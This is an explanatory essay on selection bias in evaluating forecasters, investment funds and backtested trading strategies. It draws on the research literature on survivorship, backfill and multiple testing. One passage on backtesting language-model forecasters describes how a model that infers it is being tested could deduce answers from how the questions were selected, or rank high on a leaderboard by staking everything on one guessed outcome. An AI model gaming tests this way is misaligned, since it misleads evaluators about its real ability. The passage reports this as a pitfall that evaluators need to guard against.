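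Splitting a book into statements can raise or lower the forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one volunteer who commented on the results had marked the first false and the second true. It would probably have been a miss if counted as a single prediction. Splitting lowers the score when three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, because one mistake then counts as four misses. Another commenter noted that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer speed in consecutive minutes, and nearly all would be right or wrong together.

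Differences in counting explain at most 12 points of the gap between 86 and 42 per cent, assuming that Kurzweil's 147 predictions cover the same passages as Armstrong's 172 statements and that Armstrong only split some of the predictions further. If Kurzweil's 127 hits were all genuine, each would yield at least one true statement, so at least 127 of the 172, or 74 per cent, would be true even if every extra statement were false. The other 32 points would then have to come from stricter grading. The same calculation starting from 102 hits gives 59 per cent, which is still well above what the volunteers found.

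A second group of volunteers graded the same list through a website called Youtopia. They could choose which statements to grade, and together they covered all but one. They marked only 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Since the two groups graded almost the same statements, the 12-point difference in the share marked true is probably due more to the graders than to the list. The second group was also not told to judge each statement separately from those around it, which may have contributed to the difference.

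Graders were not to give ambiguous predictions the benefit of the doubt, which Kurzweil surely did when grading his own. But they had to mark trivial predictions true and give his predictions until 2011 to come true. Armstrong concludes that even 30 per cent is much better than chance and that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster who assesses himself badly. When several commenters asked what chance would be for predictions like these, Armstrong conceded that there was no decent way to establish a base rate.

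In 2020 Armstrong asked a new group of volunteers to rate 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, and they rated them lower than the first group had rated his statements about 2009. The cut-off date mattered here too. A commenter on the first assessment noted that several of the software predictions, such as translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true only in the last few years before 2019. Another critic took the 86 per cent figure from an admiring article, graded the Wikipedia list that the article cited, and got 7 per cent. The 7 and 42 per cent figures are not comparable because they come from different lists and different graders.

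### Who chooses the questions in a tournament

Forecasting tournaments avoid many of these arguments by settling the questions and scoring rules before anyone forecasts, so participants can't later add a question they happened to get right or drop one they got wrong. From 2011 the research agency of the American intelligence services sponsored a series of tournaments in which university teams worked on the same questions. One question, released in September 2011, asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), including Tetlock, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years.

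Tournaments usually ask for probabilities and grade them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. Lower scores are better. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Even when the list of questions is fixed, forecasters' scores depend on which questions they answer if they are allowed to skip some. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, and their probabilities are exactly right on average. One answers only questions on which she is 95 per cent sure, so her expected Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The other answers only questions on which she is 60 per cent sure, so her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50 per cent. To address this, an organiser can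 require an answer to every question, or compare each forecast only with other people's forecasts on the same question.

The questions forecasters choose to answer can also reveal something about their skill. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) extends a statistical model that estimates forecasters' ability from their forecasts to include which questions each person selected, and compares it with a simpler version. Good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, and the extended model could use this pattern to estimate ability. Rubin's condition of distinctness therefore fails here. Merkle and colleagues suggest that scoring people this way might also encourage them to take part. This would work only if people could not raise their rating by answering questions carelessly, which an organiser would need to watch for.

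However well a tournament handles its participants, its results also depend on which questions it asks. The questions need answers that a judge can settle, and the sponsor wants them settled within weeks or months. A good score is therefore evidence of skill on short-range questions with clear answers, and that skill may not carry over to the slower, vaguer questions that Kurzweil tried to answer.

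### Questions chosen after the answers are known

People who test language models as forecasters face a harder version of the same problem. The sound method is to ask a model about future events and wait for the outcomes, but that can take months or years, and by then newer models have replaced it. Researchers therefore often use backtests, in which they give a model only the information available at some past date and ask about events since then. Whoever builds the question set already knows what happened. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined four such sets and found that the choice of questions often revealed the answers.

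Some questions could enter a data set only if they had one particular answer. One data set kept questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could resolve that early only if the answer was yes. If researchers started with 200 questions asking whether something would happen before 2036, and ten of those events had happened by the time they collected the questions, only those ten would enter the set, and a model that answered yes to everything would score 100 per cent. In practice such questions were a minority. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8 per cent of the data set with the Sudan question, and at least 10 per cent of another, needed no forecasting.

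A model can use this trick only if it can tell that it is being backtested and roughly what the date is. Suppose a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that she died, because the tester must already have the result. A model that doesn't know this may be scored fairly on each question, but the set will still contain too many events that happened early.

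Other researchers use news reports to write questions that somebody could have asked earlier. News covers what happened far more than what didn't, and the wording of the questions tends to reflect this. One set built this way asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of the set is similarly over-specific, though they admit the estimate is subjective. Even weak classifiers scored above 80 per cent on its yes-or-no questions. The builders had tried to balance the set by altering questions so that they resolved the other way, an approach some of the critics had used in an earlier data set of their own.

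Reporters also write less about a company after it closes. If one closes early in 2025, a question writer working from later news is unlikely to ask about its third-quarter revenue. In 2024 that would have been a reasonable question, and the correct answer would have been zero. The resulting questions favor a model that assumes every company will stay open, because few of them cover companies that closed.

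Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers. In 2024, a tester could use "Will there be a civil war by the end of 2023?" but not the same question with a 2036 deadline, because a "no" could not yet be confirmed. This rule shrinks an already small supply of questions. It also does not remove bias in topics, since many question sets draw on websites where people forecast for fun and write questions about what interests them.

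A model can also rank high on a leaderboard by luck when many answers depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model forecasting 2025 American politics from 2023, when the presidential election looked like an even bet. It could pick a winner and make all its other forecasts consistent with that result. Half the time it would fail badly, but the other half it would probably rank above a model that gave honest probabilities. Hundreds of questions about the consequences of one election may therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

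## Investment funds that drop out of the performance record

People choosing an investment fund often compare past returns in a commercial database, which may be incomplete. Some database companies delete funds that close, which produces survivorship bias. They may also add the returns a new fund earned before it joined the database. This practice, called backfill, raises average returns because managers tend to join after good years. Fund companies can also start several funds privately and open only the most successful to the public, a practice called incubation.

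Suppose a database starts the year with 100 funds. Eighty survive and return 6 per cent on average, while the other 20 lose 10 per cent on average and close. The true average return is (80 × 6 − 20 × 10) / 100, or 2.8 per cent, but an average of only the survivors gives 6 per cent. The error of 3.2 points equals the share of funds that closed (0.2) multiplied by the gap between the two groups' returns (16 points). The error is therefore small when few funds close, or when the closed funds did about as well as the rest.

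Swedroe, in *How Survivorship Biases Happen*, reports a case from the fund-data company Lipper. The 568 stock funds that existed in 1986 returned 13.4 per cent that year. When Lipper recalculated the 1986 figure in 1996, it came to 14.7 per cent, because 24 per cent of the funds had since disappeared. If every fund counts equally, the missing ones must have returned about 9.3 per cent in 1986.

### The effect of closed funds

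The most careful estimates come from researchers who traced the missing funds. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked every mutual fund (a pooled investment open to the public) that existed at the end of 1976. When one fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received. Carhart (1997), in a draft of *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, reports that their estimates of the bias ranged from zero to 2 per cent a year, depending on how they measured performance. He also cites estimates of 0.8 and 1.4 per cent from other researchers' samples. Two studies that calculated returns from the shares funds held, before deducting the funds' costs, found a bias of only 0.2 per cent, so high costs may explain much of the shortfall of funds that closed.

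The published version, *Mutual Fund Survivorship* by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), covers 2,071 American stock funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. The funds that disappeared trailed the survivors by about 4 per cent a year. Carhart and colleagues calculated what a researcher would have found by collecting only the surviving funds, for every possible sample period within those 34 years. The table gives average annual returns relative to funds with the same investment objective.

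| Length of sample | Surviving funds only | All funds | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.07 points |
| 10 years | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.66 points |
| 20 years | 1.02% | 0.08% | 0.94 points |
| 34 years | 1.30% | 0.24% | 1.06 points |

The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds usually close after several poor years, not one. Suppose a fund closes if its combined return over the past two years is too low. Its 1990 return affects the decision at the end of 1990 and again at the end of 1991. In a sample ending in 1995, the 1995 return has affected only one decision. Longer samples have a larger share of returns that have affected two decisions, so the survivors' average return rises with the length of the sample, but by less with each added year. If funds closed after one bad year, each return would affect only one decision and the bias would be the same at any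 length.

The 258 funds that closed outright had trailed similar funds by 0.45 points a month, and the 417 that merged into other funds had trailed by 0.19. Another 36 left for unknown reasons or because the database's managers dropped them, and they had beaten similar funds by 0.03 points a month. Leaving out those 36 would hardly change the average, since their disappearance seems to have had little to do with their returns. Even this database has no returns for 53 of the funds that disappeared, so the true bias is probably a little larger than the table shows.

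Survivorship also affects how one fund compares with others. Suppose a fund ranks 50th among the 80 survivors in the first example. It beat 30 of the other 79, which looks below average. If all 20 closed funds did worse, it beat 50 of the other 99, which is about average. *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard* (2018) points out that leaving out failed strategies makes each surviving manager look worse against the others and the industry as a whole look better.

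### Whether good funds stay good

Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that leaving closed funds out of the data can make past returns appear to predict future ones when they do not. Suppose no manager has any skill, but some take much larger risks than others. Risky funds that lose badly close, so the risky funds that remain have a higher average return than the safer funds in every year of the sample. They also make up a large share of each year's best performers. Among the surviving funds, last year's winners will therefore tend to win again. Brown and colleagues concluded that this effect could be strong enough to account for the published evidence that fund returns were predictable.

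Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, repeated the simulation with 600 funds that had no skill, removing the worst 10 per cent each year, which left 393 after four years. When they split the survivors into a better and a worse half, the better half went on to do better. But when they split them into eight groups, the worst group did better the following year than the groups just above it. A fund with a very poor return that was just good enough to survive was most likely a risky one, and the risky funds that survived did well in their other years.

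Among real funds, by contrast, the next year's performance rose almost steadily from the worst group to the best. Hendricks and colleagues took this as evidence that good and bad performance really did persist, at least over short periods.

Later work added evidence against the 1992 conclusion. Carhart and colleagues found *less* persistence in data on survivors alone than in the full data. If funds close after several bad years, repeated losers drop out of the data while losers that recover stay in, so past losers look more likely to recover than they are. In a 1998 working paper, Carpenter and Lynch simulated fund returns and found that closing funds after one bad period created false persistence, but never as much as then-recent studies had found in real data.

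Survivorship can therefore make managers' past results look more or less predictive than they are, depending on why funds close. The persistence in the full data is still weak evidence of skill, because most of it disappeared once Carhart and colleagues allowed for the kinds of shares each fund held.

### Backfill, incubation and revised histories

Hedge funds are private funds for wealthy investors and institutions. Liang (2010), in *Hedge Funds*, notes that the funds report to databases only voluntarily, and that studies using different databases have found different amounts of survivorship bias. Most published estimates of this bias for hedge funds are around 2 to 3 per cent a year, well above those for mutual funds.

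Voluntary reporting also makes backfill possible. Suppose two new hedge funds each run for two years before approaching a database. One returns 15 per cent a year, joins, and supplies its history. The other loses 5 per cent a year and never joins. The database now shows an average return of 15 per cent for those two years, when the true average of the two funds was 5 per cent. This happens even if neither fund ever closes, so keeping the records of closed funds doesn't solve the problem.

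William Fung and David Hsieh measured the effect in *Performance Characteristics of Hedge Funds and Commodity Funds* (2000). They dropped the first twelve months of each hedge fund's returns, assuming these were mostly backfilled, and the average annual return fell by about 1.4 percentage points. This method is rough because it keeps any backfilled returns after the first twelve months and drops some returns that funds reported as they earned them. If a database records when each fund joined, researchers can instead drop all earlier returns.

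Incubation is similar, but the fund company does the selecting. Hendricks and colleagues describe managers who run a set of funds for a closed group of investors, open those with excellent records to the public, and tend to discontinue the rest. Suppose a company starts ten private funds whose managers have no skill, so that each fund has an even chance of beating the market in any year. There is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one will beat it three years running. The company can then open that fund to the public with a genuine three-year record, just as the publisher of the stock-tip letters could show his last reader ten correct forecasts.

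In *Mutual Fund Incubation* (2010), Richard Evans found that American mutual funds in incubation beat funds that had started publicly by 3.5 per cent a year, after adjusting for risk, but lost this advantage once they opened to the public. Leaving out each fund's early years removed the bias, whereas leaving out small funds did not. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (2010), Rohleder, Scholz and Wilkens found no significant outperformance among new mutual funds in general, which suggests that incubation inflates the records of some new funds without much affecting the average.

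Even funds that stay in a database may revise returns they have already reported. Andrew Patton, Tarun Ramadorai and Michael Streatfield compared copies of hedge-fund databases saved at different times between 2007 and 2011. *Change You Can Believe In?* (2015) reports that these revisions were routine and partly predictable from the funds' characteristics, so they were not purely random corrections. Funds that had revised their returns later performed worse than funds that never had. A revision can lower a past return as well as raise it, so it doesn't prove that a manager was trying to make the record look better. But an investor who sees only the latest copy can't tell which returns the manager has changed.

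### Funds that leave while doing well

Funds may also drop out because they have succeeded. A hedge fund that has raised as much money as it can invest has little reason to keep advertising its returns, so its manager may stop reporting them after an excellent run. Losing these funds would make the database average too low. *The Performance of Hedge Funds* (Carl Ackermann, Richard McEnally and David Ravenscraft, 1999) found signs that this effect roughly cancelled out the upward bias from missing funds that had failed.

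The returns of hedge funds that do not report to commercial databases are hard to find. Adam Aiken, Christopher Clifford and Jesse Ellis obtained some for *Out of the Dark* (2013) from the regulatory filings of investment companies that held stakes in hedge funds. Funds that reported to databases did significantly better than those that did not, mainly because the non-reporters had more very bad results.

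Vikas Agarwal, Vyacheslav Fos and Wei Jiang used a different source, the share holdings that large managers must file with the American regulator. In *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings* (2013), they found that funds began reporting after unusually good returns that did not last, and that returns got worse after funds stopped reporting. The gap between reporting and non-reporting funds was significant on only some measures of performance. Some strong funds surely leave, but on this evidence there are too few of them to reverse the bias.

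The IAA Active Managers Council, a trade group for investment managers, raises a different objection in *Rethinking Survivorship Bias in Active/Passive Comparisons* (2021). It accepts that closed funds did worse on average, but argues that some closed through bad luck or for reasons unrelated to performance, so correcting for survivorship bias can understate managers' skill. The group has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about luck is sound. Suppose 100 funds have no skill, and each is equally likely to beat or trail the market by 10 points in any year. The 50 that trail in the first year close, and the other 50 continue for a second.

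The survivors beat the market by 5 points a year on average, which is too high. A researcher who averages each fund's own record and then averages all 100 results gets −2.5 points, which is too low because the closed funds had no second year in which their luck could even out. Averaging all the funds that existed in each year, and then averaging the years, gives the correct answer of zero.

This affects some published corrections more than others. Carhart and colleagues averaged within each period first, but *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, a study of American stock funds from 1991 to 2020 by the fund company Dimensional, compares medians across funds. The median fund trailed its benchmark by 0.84 per cent a year among survivors and by 1.44 per cent among all funds. The figure for all funds is closer to what investors received, but it probably understates the skill of the typical manager.

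### The list of shares in a backtest

Researchers can make the same mistake without fund data when they backtest a trading model. They need a list of shares to test it on, and the easiest to find is the current membership of a stock index. Nobody could have known that list at the start of the test period. It leaves out companies that have since failed or shrunk, and may include some that joined only because their prices rose.

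Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, measured the effect for the NIFTY Smallcap 250, an index of smaller Indian companies, by comparing two equally weighted portfolios between September 2016 and September 2025. One held the 252 current members, and the other drew on all 1,437 companies that Ranse estimated had ever belonged.

| | Current members | All past and current members |
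|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 26.17% | 21.23% |
| Volatility (standard deviation of returns) | 22.6% | 20.0% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.160 | 1.063 |

Using current members overstated the return by nearly 5 percentage points a year. It raised the Sharpe ratio by only 9 per cent, because the portfolio of current members was also more volatile. Ranse assumed a risk-free rate of zero, which makes the increase look smaller. At a rate of 6 per cent, the ratios would be about 0.89 and 0.76, so using current members would raise the ratio by about 17 per cent.

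The exchange does not publish past membership lists for the index, so Ranse had to reconstruct them. The index ranks companies by the market value of their tradable shares, but Ranse ranked them by the value of shares traded and selected those ranked 151 to 400 at the end of each quarter. A burst of trading could put a company on the list, so the total of 1,437 companies is probably too high. Ranse estimates that the past lists are 85 to 90 per cent accurate, largely because the method identified all 252 current members. That result is doubtful, because the method selects only 250 companies at a time.

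Ranse also repeated the test with larger companies given more weight, and the bias changed direction. The current members returned 6.24 per cent a year, 2 points less than the full list. Ranse attributes this to the many companies that left the index because they had grown too large for it, whose success counts for more when weights depend on size. Of the 1,185 companies that left, Ranse classed only 232 as delisted, meaning their shares no longer traded. The rest were split about equally between companies that had outgrown the index and companies that had shrunk. Ranse suggests taking 20 to 25 per cent off the return of any backtest that uses only current members, but this would increase the error for the size-weighted portfolio.

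Researchers who test language models as traders need share lists too, and few discuss the problem. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that two (1.2 per cent) mentioned survivorship bias. They recommend that the list for each date in a test include every company trading on that date, even if it later failed. Some of the other 162 papers may have done this, but a reader would have to check their data to find out.

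## Reporting the best of many backtests

A researcher with a complete list of shares can still produce a misleading backtest by trying many strategies and reporting the best one. A company that incubates ten funds and opens one does much the same, but researchers can run many more backtests because they are far cheaper than funds. Each version of a strategy they try is a trial, and a strategy with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions.

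### The best of *N* worthless strategies

Suppose that every version is worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured ratios will still differ by chance. Over *y* years of data they are roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√*y*, or about 0.45 for five years. Bailey and colleagues approximate the expected value of the highest annual ratio among *N* independent trials:

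expected best ≈ (1/√*y*) × [(1 − γ) *Z*<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/*N*) + γ *Z*<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

Here *Z*<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and *e* is about 2.718. The weights come from extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest of many random draws. With ten trials, the first term uses 1.28, the value that one draw in 10 exceeds, and the second uses 1.79, the value that one draw in 27 exceeds. Their weighted average is 1.57, and dividing by √5 gives 0.70 for five years of data.

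| Independent trials, all worthless | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years | Years of data at which the expected best is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

The example strategy in the first section had an annual ratio of 0.87. Someone who tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of prices should expect the best one to have a higher ratio than that. Going from 10 trials to 1,000 only about doubles the expected best ratio, so much of the inflation comes from the first few dozen trials.

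Bailey and colleagues also searched for a monthly trading rule in 1,000 days of simulated prices that moved at random. They tried 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding time, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the other combinations gave a probability of less than 1 per cent that its true ratio was below zero, although the prices contained no pattern.

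Once such a strategy goes live, its expected ratio is zero, or possibly lower. If all the versions must end with the same average profit over the whole period, whichever did best in the first half must do worst in the second. Bailey and colleagues simulated this case and another in which profits drift back towards a long-run level, and in both, the versions with the best backtests had the worst later results. They conclude that a good backtest that isn't adjusted for the number of trials is a sign of future losses. That conclusion depends on real returns reversing in the same way, but the studies of live trading described below found that typical returns shrank but stayed positive.

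### Minimum backtest length

The last column of the table gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. To get it, they solve the formula for *y*:

minimum length in years ≈ (bracketed term ÷ target Sharpe ratio)<sup>2</sup>

For 45 trials the bracketed term is 2.24, so a target ratio of 1 requires a backtest of five years. For seven trials it requires about two years. A simpler formula, 2 ln(*N*) divided by the square of the target, gives an upper bound on the required length, which is 7.6 years for 45 trials.

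Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum backtest length as necessary but not sufficient. With exactly five years of data, the best of 45 worthless strategies will still show a ratio above 1 about 44 per cent of the time. With ten years, this happens about 3.5 per cent of the time. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) also distinguishes the minimum backtest length from the minimum track record length, which is the amount of data needed to judge a single strategy, regardless of how many others the researcher tried.

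### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The minimum length is a rough check on a search. For a check on the strategy that won it, Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a score that allows for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The first step is to calculate the ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce:

SR<sub>0</sub> = √*V* × [(1 − γ) *Z*<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/*N*) + γ *Z*<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

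This is the earlier formula with √*V* in place of 1/√*y*, where *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The second step measures how far the reported ratio, SR, exceeds this threshold:

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR<sub>0</sub>) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − γ<sub>3</sub>SR + ((γ<sub>4</sub> − 1)/4) SR<sup>2</sup>) ]

*T* is the number of returns, and both ratios are for a single period, such as a day. The skewness γ<sub>3</sub> is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis γ<sub>4</sub> is high when extreme returns of either kind are common. Φ converts the result into a probability. Analysts usually look for a score of at least 0.95.

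The tutorial *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) supplies the inputs for this example. A strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, and its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. It is the best of 100 trials whose annual ratios have a variance of 0.5, so the threshold is √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79. At 250 trading days a year, the daily ratios are 0.158 for the strategy and 0.113 for the threshold. Multiplying the difference of 0.045 by √1,249 gives 1.59. Dividing that by 1.24, to allow for skewness and kurtosis, gives 1.28, which corresponds to a score of 0.90.

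The same returns earn very different scores if the researcher made a different number of trials with the same variance.

| Trials | Threshold (annual Sharpe ratio) | Deflated Sharpe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 46 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.64 |

An outsider who has the strategy's returns can calculate everything in the second formula except the threshold, which depends on *N* and *V*. Both describe backtests she has never seen. Bailey and colleagues say that without the number of trials it is "impossible to assess the risk of overfitting", and that researchers almost never report this number. Researchers may not know it themselves. *QuantCortex* (2026), a study of ways to audit backtests, deals with an incomplete trial history by reporting results only for the strategies in the study, without correcting for the search.

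The test is also strict. If all 100 strategies were worthless and their ratios differed only by chance, the best would score above 0.95 in fewer than two searches out of a thousand. A researcher who insists on that score will therefore reject many strategies with a modest real advantage. A low score means the evidence for a strategy is weak, but it doesn't show that the strategy is worthless.

Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* (2013) corrects for the search differently. If *p* is the probability that one worthless strategy would do as well as the reported one, the probability that at least one of *N* independent worthless strategies would is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years has a *p* of 0.0008. With 200 trials, the corrected probability is 0.15, the same as for a single untuned strategy with a ratio of 0.32, so the correction cuts the ratio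 by 57 per cent. The same method would reduce a ratio of 1.5 only to about 1.28. Harvey and Liu therefore object to the common practice of halving every backtested ratio, which cuts weak results too little and strong ones too much.

### Counting trials that resemble each other

The formulas assume that the trials are independent, which is true of few real searches. A popular strategy is to own a share whenever its average price over a short period is above its average over a longer one. Versions with a 50-day and a 51-day average will hold the same shares on nearly every day, so testing both is hardly more likely to produce a good result by chance than testing one.

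If the 8,800 rules in the seasonal search had been independent, the expected best ratio over four years would have been about 1.9. The best was 1.27, which is roughly what a hundred independent trials would produce. One search is only a loose guide, but it suggests that the effective number of trials may be a small fraction of the number of backtests.

Estimates of the effective number depend on the method used. Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a set of data. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* applies a similar technique to the strategies' settings, but very different settings can produce similar trades. An outsider can't make either calculation without a list of the trials. Harvey and Liu point out that counting only a researcher's own trials can understate the number, because other people have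 searched the same price history and she benefits from their trials when she builds on their published results. They conclude that choosing the number of tests takes some judgement.

Recent papers show that even an imprecise count of trials is useful. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a ledger of everything the researchers tried, which came to 545 trials when they evaluated their planned strategies on 139 days of data. The threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, and none of the strategies came near it. Many of the trials were not backtests, so 545 is probably too high. The researchers later used a count of 1,620 for some exploratory strategies, and by the same formula the threshold would be about 0.29 a day. Tripling the count raised the threshold by only about a tenth. Counting 50 trials as one is a much more serious error, because it removes the threshold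 altogether.

*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) reports the best of 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. That rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated score of 0.423. A score below 0.5 means that the rule did worse than the best of 901 worthless rules would be expected to do. A reader who didn't know that 901 rules had been tested would have seen a small but positive result.

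### What happened when banks' strategies went live

Investment banks use backtests to sell rule-based strategies, and researchers can compare those backtests with live results. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez did this for 215 alternative beta strategies in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016). Such strategies follow fixed formulas to exploit known sources of return, for example by buying shares that look cheap. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio between backtest and live trading was 73 per cent, and the size of the fall was linked to the strategy's complexity. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives the median ratios as 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live, for products from 15 banks.

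A rough calculation shows how many trials could produce such a gap. The backtests averaged 10.7 years, so a measured annual ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.31. A bank would need about 13,000 independent trials to expect a best measured ratio of 1.20 if every version had a true ratio of zero, but only about 300 if every version had a true ratio of 0.31. Moderate searching among strategies with some real value would be enough. This fits Bailey and colleagues' suspicion that successful backtests usually combine a valid idea with some overfitting. The calculation doesn't show that the banks ran 300 trials, and they have not said how many they ran.

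According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the researchers selected the 215 strategies from a database of about 3,000, keeping the unique ones that had enough data. If the data requirement removed products that banks had withdrawn soon after launch, the true fall may be larger.

Later data from Lennkh's firm, Clear Alpha, give this some support. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, an article on Risk.net, reports that the Sharpe ratios of retired strategies fell by 90 per cent after launch, compared with 73 per cent for similar live ones. Banks had withdrawn 1,677 products since 2010 and still offered 2,434. Counting each strategy once, regardless of currency or leverage, left about 110 retired and 300 live. Lennkh thought the larger falls might partly explain the withdrawals. He also mentioned stricter rules on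 running indices, which made it expensive to keep products with no investors. Pierre Mendelsohn, a former Morgan Stanley executive, described the withdrawals as a normal result of launching products to see which attract money.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) compares the returns of 1,726 strategies, sold by ten institutions between 2009 and 2025, in the twelve months before and after each launch. When returns were adjusted to a common level of risk, the average fell from 4.1 to 1.0 per cent a year, equivalent to Sharpe ratios of 0.41 and 0.10. Overfitting isn't the only possible reason for the fall.

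Liu argues that a backtest mostly captures market conditions before launch. A strategy that returned 10 points more than another before launch tended to return 1.4 points more afterwards. When Liu measured live returns against the average of similar strategies, that difference shrank to about 0.3 points. Most of the apparent difference in quality between strategies came from the type of strategy and how that type was performing. The comparison group included other strategies' backtests, which may be inflated too, but Liu reports nearly the same result with live strategies only.

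Liu also sorted the strategies by how well their type had done in the year before launch. Those launched after the weakest conditions improved by about 0.8 points, while those launched after the strongest fell by 3.5 to 4.5 points. This is what one would expect if banks launch products after good years that do not last. The regression that Liu treats as the formal test is harder to interpret. Liu defines the change as live performance minus earlier performance, so a positive coefficient on market conditions should mean that strategies launched after good years held up better relative to similar ones. The coefficient is positive, yet Liu interprets it as showing that they did worse.

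If Liu is right about the main cause, a count of trials would not reveal it, because a bank could test one strategy once and still mislead its clients by launching it straight after its best year. In that case, the selection rule is how the bank chose the launch date. Liu's data also leave out strategies that the institutions tested but never launched, so the average fall for all the strategies they considered was probably larger.

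### The dispute over published predictors

Academics have published hundreds of characteristics, such as a company's size or its recent returns, that appear to predict which shares will do best. The evidence for each is a kind of backtest, and nobody knows how many failed attempts went unpublished. Harvey and Liu cite a count of at least 316 tested characteristics and add that the true number could be thousands higher.

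The count comes from a 2016 article they wrote with Heqing Zhu. Researchers usually accept a predictor if its *t*-ratio, its average return divided by the standard error, is about 2 or more. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued that a new predictor should reach 3, and that most published findings in financial economics are probably false.

R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, also in 2016, tested 97 predictors of stock returns on data from after the original studies' samples. Returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. They treated the 26 per cent as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, because few investors could have been trading on the findings yet. They attributed the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

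Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reported a harsher result in 2020. They rebuilt 452 predictors in a way that limits the influence of very small companies, and 65 per cent failed to reach the ordinary t-statistic threshold of 1.96. With a threshold of 2.78, which allows for multiple tests, 82 per cent failed.

Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann estimated in the same year that publication bias had inflated the returns of 156 predictors by much less, with corrected returns only 12 per cent lower. If the published predictors were just noise selected for *t*-ratios above 2, they argue, only about 6 per cent would have *t*-ratios above 3, and about one in 700 would be above 4. Published *t*-ratios are spread far more widely than that.

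Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from 153 predictors in 93 countries. As Liu summarises their work, most predictors held up on new data, though the strongest weakened after publication. Their Bayesian model pulls each estimate towards those of related predictors, as in Senn's example of drugs from one chemical family. Under the usual corrections, each extra predictor counts as another trial and raises the threshold for the rest, but in their model a group of related predictors that all work strengthens the evidence for each member.

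The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. Chen and Zimmermann tried to reproduce the original calculations, while Hou, Xue and Zhang changed how the portfolios were built. A predictor that works mainly among tiny companies can pass the first test and fail the second even if no one hid a trial. Hou and colleagues' result matters to an investor who can't buy many shares in tiny companies, but it is weaker evidence that authors reported only their best attempts.

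Chen and Zimmermann estimate the effect of selection alone at 12 per cent, and McLean and Pontiff put it at 26 per cent at most, so the estimates are closer together than the headlines suggest. Both are well below the fall in the banks' strategies, although the bank study measured Sharpe ratios and McLean and Pontiff measured returns. One possible reason for the smaller figures is that other academics can rebuild a published predictor from its description and test it on new data. Nobody has counted the original trials, so Chen and Zimmermann had to infer the bias from published results.

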